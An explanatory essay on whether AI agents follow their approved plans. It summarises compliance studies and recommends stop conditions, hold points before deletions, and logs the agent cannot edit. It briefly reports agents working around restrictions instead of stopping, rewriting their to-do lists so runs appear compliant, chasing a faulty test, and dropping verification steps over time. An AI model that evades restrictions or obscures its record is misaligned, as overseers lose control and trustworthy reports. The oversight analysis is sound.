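Usually, nothing in the software forces an agent to follow the plan in its instructions. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs in which agents tried to repair software. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch. The researchers compared this plan with seven other settings. One had no plan, two left out a phase, two added one or more phases, one changed the order, and one repeated the standard plan to the agent every five steps.

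They scored each run on how well it complied with its plan, using three measures:

- Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run at least once.
- Order is the largest number of phases that first appear in the planned sequence, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
- Fidelity is the number of phases in the plan divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run combined. It falls when the agent does kinds of work that the plan doesn't mention.

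The compliance score is the geometric mean of the three:

(coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

In one run, the agent wrote tests for the bug in steps 1 to 4 and read the code in steps 5 to 7. It first patched the code at step 8 and first validated the patch at step 10. All four phases appear, so coverage is 1. Three of them (reproduce, patch and validate) first appear in the planned sequence, so order is 3/4. The agent did nothing outside the plan, so fidelity is 1. The score is the cube root of the product of these three values (0.75), or 0.91. An agent that read the code, patched it and submitted the result without any tests would score 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, or 0.63 overall. Both runs failed to fix the bug.

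The score weights all phases equally, which makes it a poor measure of safety. An agent that skips the comparison in the archive plan scores 0.83. An agent that completes all four steps but also does four harmless kinds of extra work scores 0.79, even though only the first risks losing files.

All four models fixed fewer bugs without the standard plan. Successful runs complied with the plan significantly more than failed runs for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but not for DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini followed the plan more closely on hard problems, which it was more likely to fail.

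Liu and colleagues also found that an incomplete plan did more damage than no plan, and one of their results suggests why. With no plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often wrote a test to reproduce the bug by default. They did so less consistently when the plan included every phase except that one, apparently because they treated the omission as a sign that the test was unnecessary. If this also happens in other tasks, a plan that leaves out a backup could stop an agent from making one it would otherwise have made.

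Removing a phase hurt some models more than others. DeepSeek-V3 did only slightly worse without the validation phase. DeepSeek-R1 did much worse without the reproduction phase, but in 349 cases it produced malformed commands, which has little to do with the quality of the plan. All four models are also weaker than today's best models.

Even a good plan sometimes led to worse results. On some problems, agents with the standard plan wrote an incorrect test and then kept changing their patches to satisfy it. Without a plan, the same models skipped the test and fixed the bug. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models had seen some of these fixes in training, so this is weak evidence for letting agents skip tests.

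Repeating the plan every five steps raised success for all the models, but it clearly improved compliance only for DeepSeek-V3. The office manager could easily ask for the plan to be repeated in the same way, along with the limits in the external standard. Liu and colleagues advise developers to monitor compliance without trying to maximise it, which seems right because the agents often had good reasons to depart from the plan.

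### How closely agents follow their own plans

Agents don't reliably follow plans they wrote themselves either. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, three models wrote plans, then carried them out with an ordinary agent program that didn't enforce the steps. A checker counted a run as faithful if every step it could match to an action happened in the declared order, with extra actions allowed in between. The share of faithful runs ranged from 12% for Gemma-4-26B on software repair to 68% for DeepSeek-V4 on a set of web tasks. The paper's summary gives a range of 22% to 45% for three of the four benchmarks, but the detailed results for those three include the 12% result.

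The models were less likely to follow longer plans. On ALFWorld, the simulated household tasks, they kept to 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of plans with six or seven. If the chance of keeping each step had been the same as in the shorter plans, they would have kept to about 23% to 36% of the longer ones. Longer plans may belong to harder tasks, or agents may lose track of them. In either case, a reviewer who approves a ten-step plan shouldn't assume that the agent will carry out all ten steps in order.

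DeepSeek-V4's score on ALFWorld rose from 48% to 92% when it ran in a program that enforces a plan's structure, but most of that gain didn't come from enforcement alone. A program that made the model follow a fixed plan reached 56%, and one that let it revise the remaining steps after each action reached 63%. The program that reached 92% tried several plans separately and kept the best result. That works in a simulated kitchen, where each attempt can start afresh, but the office manager's agent can't start afresh after deleting the contracts.

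Whether fixed plans or constant revision worked better varied across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Revision did better in seven and the fixed plan in five, often by small margins. On software repair, for example, Gemma-4-26B succeeded 25% of the time with a fixed plan and 17% with constant revision.

A model also rated the quality of the household plans, but its ratings barely predicted which tasks would succeed (the correlations were at most 0.18). A good rating from a general-purpose judge is therefore not enough reason to follow a plan rigidly.

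### Which departures to allow

Reviewers mainly approve a plan's effects, so an agent can reasonably change how it does a step if the effects stay the same. It shouldn't have to ask first as long as the step still produces its stated result, the action is reversible, and the agent touches only what the standard allows. It should still log the change.

The agent should stop when a check fails, when it is denied access, or when the next step's preconditions aren't true. The plan may still be sound in these cases, and a person may be able to fix the problem and let the run continue. The plan should go back to the reviewer if the run shows that one of its assumptions was false, or if the agent wants to add, drop or reorder a step that changes something.

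| What happens during the archive plan | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The connection drops, and the agent restarts the copying | Continue and log it | The result is the same and the originals are untouched |
| The agent lists a folder again before copying it | Continue and log it | Listing a folder changes nothing |
| A folder refuses the agent access | Stop | Someone has to decide whether the agent should have access |
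| Some copies still don't match after a second attempt | Stop | Deleting those originals would lose files |
| The archive disk has room for only half the files | Send the plan back | The plan assumed there was enough room |
| The agent wants to skip the comparison to save time | Send the plan back | The deletion is safe only if the copies are good |

The conditions for stopping need to be explicit. "Stop if something seems wrong" can cause the same confusion as "if conditions degrade", while "stop if any copy differs from its original after two attempts" is much less ambiguous. The conditions also need to be narrow. If 2% of steps trigger a needless stop, about a third of 20-step runs will stop at least once, and the manager may start letting runs continue without checking why they stopped.

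Even a clear instruction fails if the agent doesn't realise it applies. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-sol subgoals that were impossible to reach from the current state of a puzzle. It handed only 0.4% of them back to the planner. When it also received the relevant facts about the puzzle from another model, it handed back 94.5%. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. So where possible, software outside the agent should test the conditions for stopping. For example, a short script can compare the size of the old files with the free space on the archive disk before the copying starts.

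Li and colleagues also tried pausing the run when the planner and the actor gave conflicting accounts of the current state, and having the two models discuss the difference. This raised the success rate on the MiniGrid puzzles from 38.6% to 54.4%. An organisation could use the same check whenever one model hands work to another.

Stopping can do harm, for example when an agent is halfway through moving a company's email to a new server. US federal regulations (eCFR) allow a nuclear plant to depart from a licence condition in an emergency, when the public needs protection immediately and no permitted action that would protect it as well is apparent. At a minimum, a senior operator or another suitably licensed operator must approve the departure. An agent's plan can similarly name the person who may authorise an emergency departure. It should also give a safe fallback for each step, such as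 routing email back to the old server, that the agent can use if nobody answers.

### Where to put hold points

A hold point is a place in a job where work must wait for someone's consent. FindLaw's *Licensee and certificate holder inspection* reproduces a US nuclear regulation that uses hold points for mandatory inspections and requires the work documents to mark them.

The most important hold point in an agent's plan comes just before the first irreversible action. By then, the agent has done the reversible work, so the reviewer can look at actual results as well as intentions. In the archive plan, the hold point belongs immediately before the deletion, and in the earlier plan to free disk space, it belongs before Step 5, which deletes the snapshots.

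The reviewer should approve a specific action at a hold point. The agent should list the files, state how many copies matched, and name any file that exists nowhere else, because "Proceed to Step 4?" gives the manager very little information. The approval then covers that list, and the agent can't add to it later.

Approvals, like dry runs, go out of date, so the software should check each file just before deleting it to make sure nobody has changed it since the comparison. This solves the problem of the edited contract without giving the agent any discretion, because the check is part of the approved plan.

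Permissions enforce a hold point better than instructions do, because Claude models have worked around restrictions instead of stopping. The manager can let the agent read and copy files from the start, and grant permission to delete only after approving the list.

A plan should have few hold points, because people approve plans too readily even when they see only a handful. A planner can often reduce the number by moving irreversible steps to the end. If a plan would delete files from five folders at five different times, the agent could prepare all five lists first and ask for approval once.

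### What the record of a run shows

A reviewer needs an unaltered copy of the approved plan to tell whether the plan or its execution failed. Many agents rewrite their to-do lists as they work, so a run will nearly always appear to match the latest version. The approved plan, the approvals and the log of actions should therefore be stored where the agent can't edit them.

Suppose the firm loses 12 contracts. According to the log, the comparison found 12 bad copies at 14:50, and the agent deleted all the originals at 15:10. If the approved plan was to compare the copies and then delete the originals, the agent followed it, and the plan was flawed because it didn't cover bad copies. If the plan was to delete only originals with matching copies, the execution was faulty.

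An investigator can start by finding the first point where the recorded state differs from the state the plan predicted, then check whether the agent had departed from the plan by then. A departure may not be the cause of the loss. Suppose the agent skipped the comparison, but all the copies were good and the contracts disappeared a month later because the archive disk failed. Skipping the comparison was an execution fault, but it did no harm. The firm lost its contracts because the plan left them on a single disk. To test this, the investigator can replay the approved plan exactly on a copy of the starting files and see whether the loss still occurs.

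It can be hard to tell whether an agent departed from its plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, two people independently judged whether agents had kept to their plans in 100 household runs. Their agreement was only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the automatic checker agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. This low agreement makes the study's percentages less certain. Departures are easier to judge when the plan gives an observable result for each step, such as "the log lists every file as matched or unmatched".

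Records of successful runs are useful too. Dekker points out that departures from procedure may be just as common before safe outcomes as before accidents, so finding them after an accident doesn't show that they caused it. An organisation that finds departures in 70% of its failed runs needs to know the percentage for successful runs before blaming the agents. If agents depart from the plan at the same step in most runs and the results are good, that step is probably wrong, like the pump step at the alkylation unit.

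Repeated success can also hide a growing risk. Dekker describes how each small departure that turns out well can become the new norm, so the next departure is small compared with that norm. An agent that keeps notes between jobs could drift in the same way. After three clean-ups in which every copy matched, it might note that comparing files is a waste of time and leave the comparison out of its next plan. A reviewer who sees only that plan won't know the step existed, so the reviewer should also read the agent's notes.
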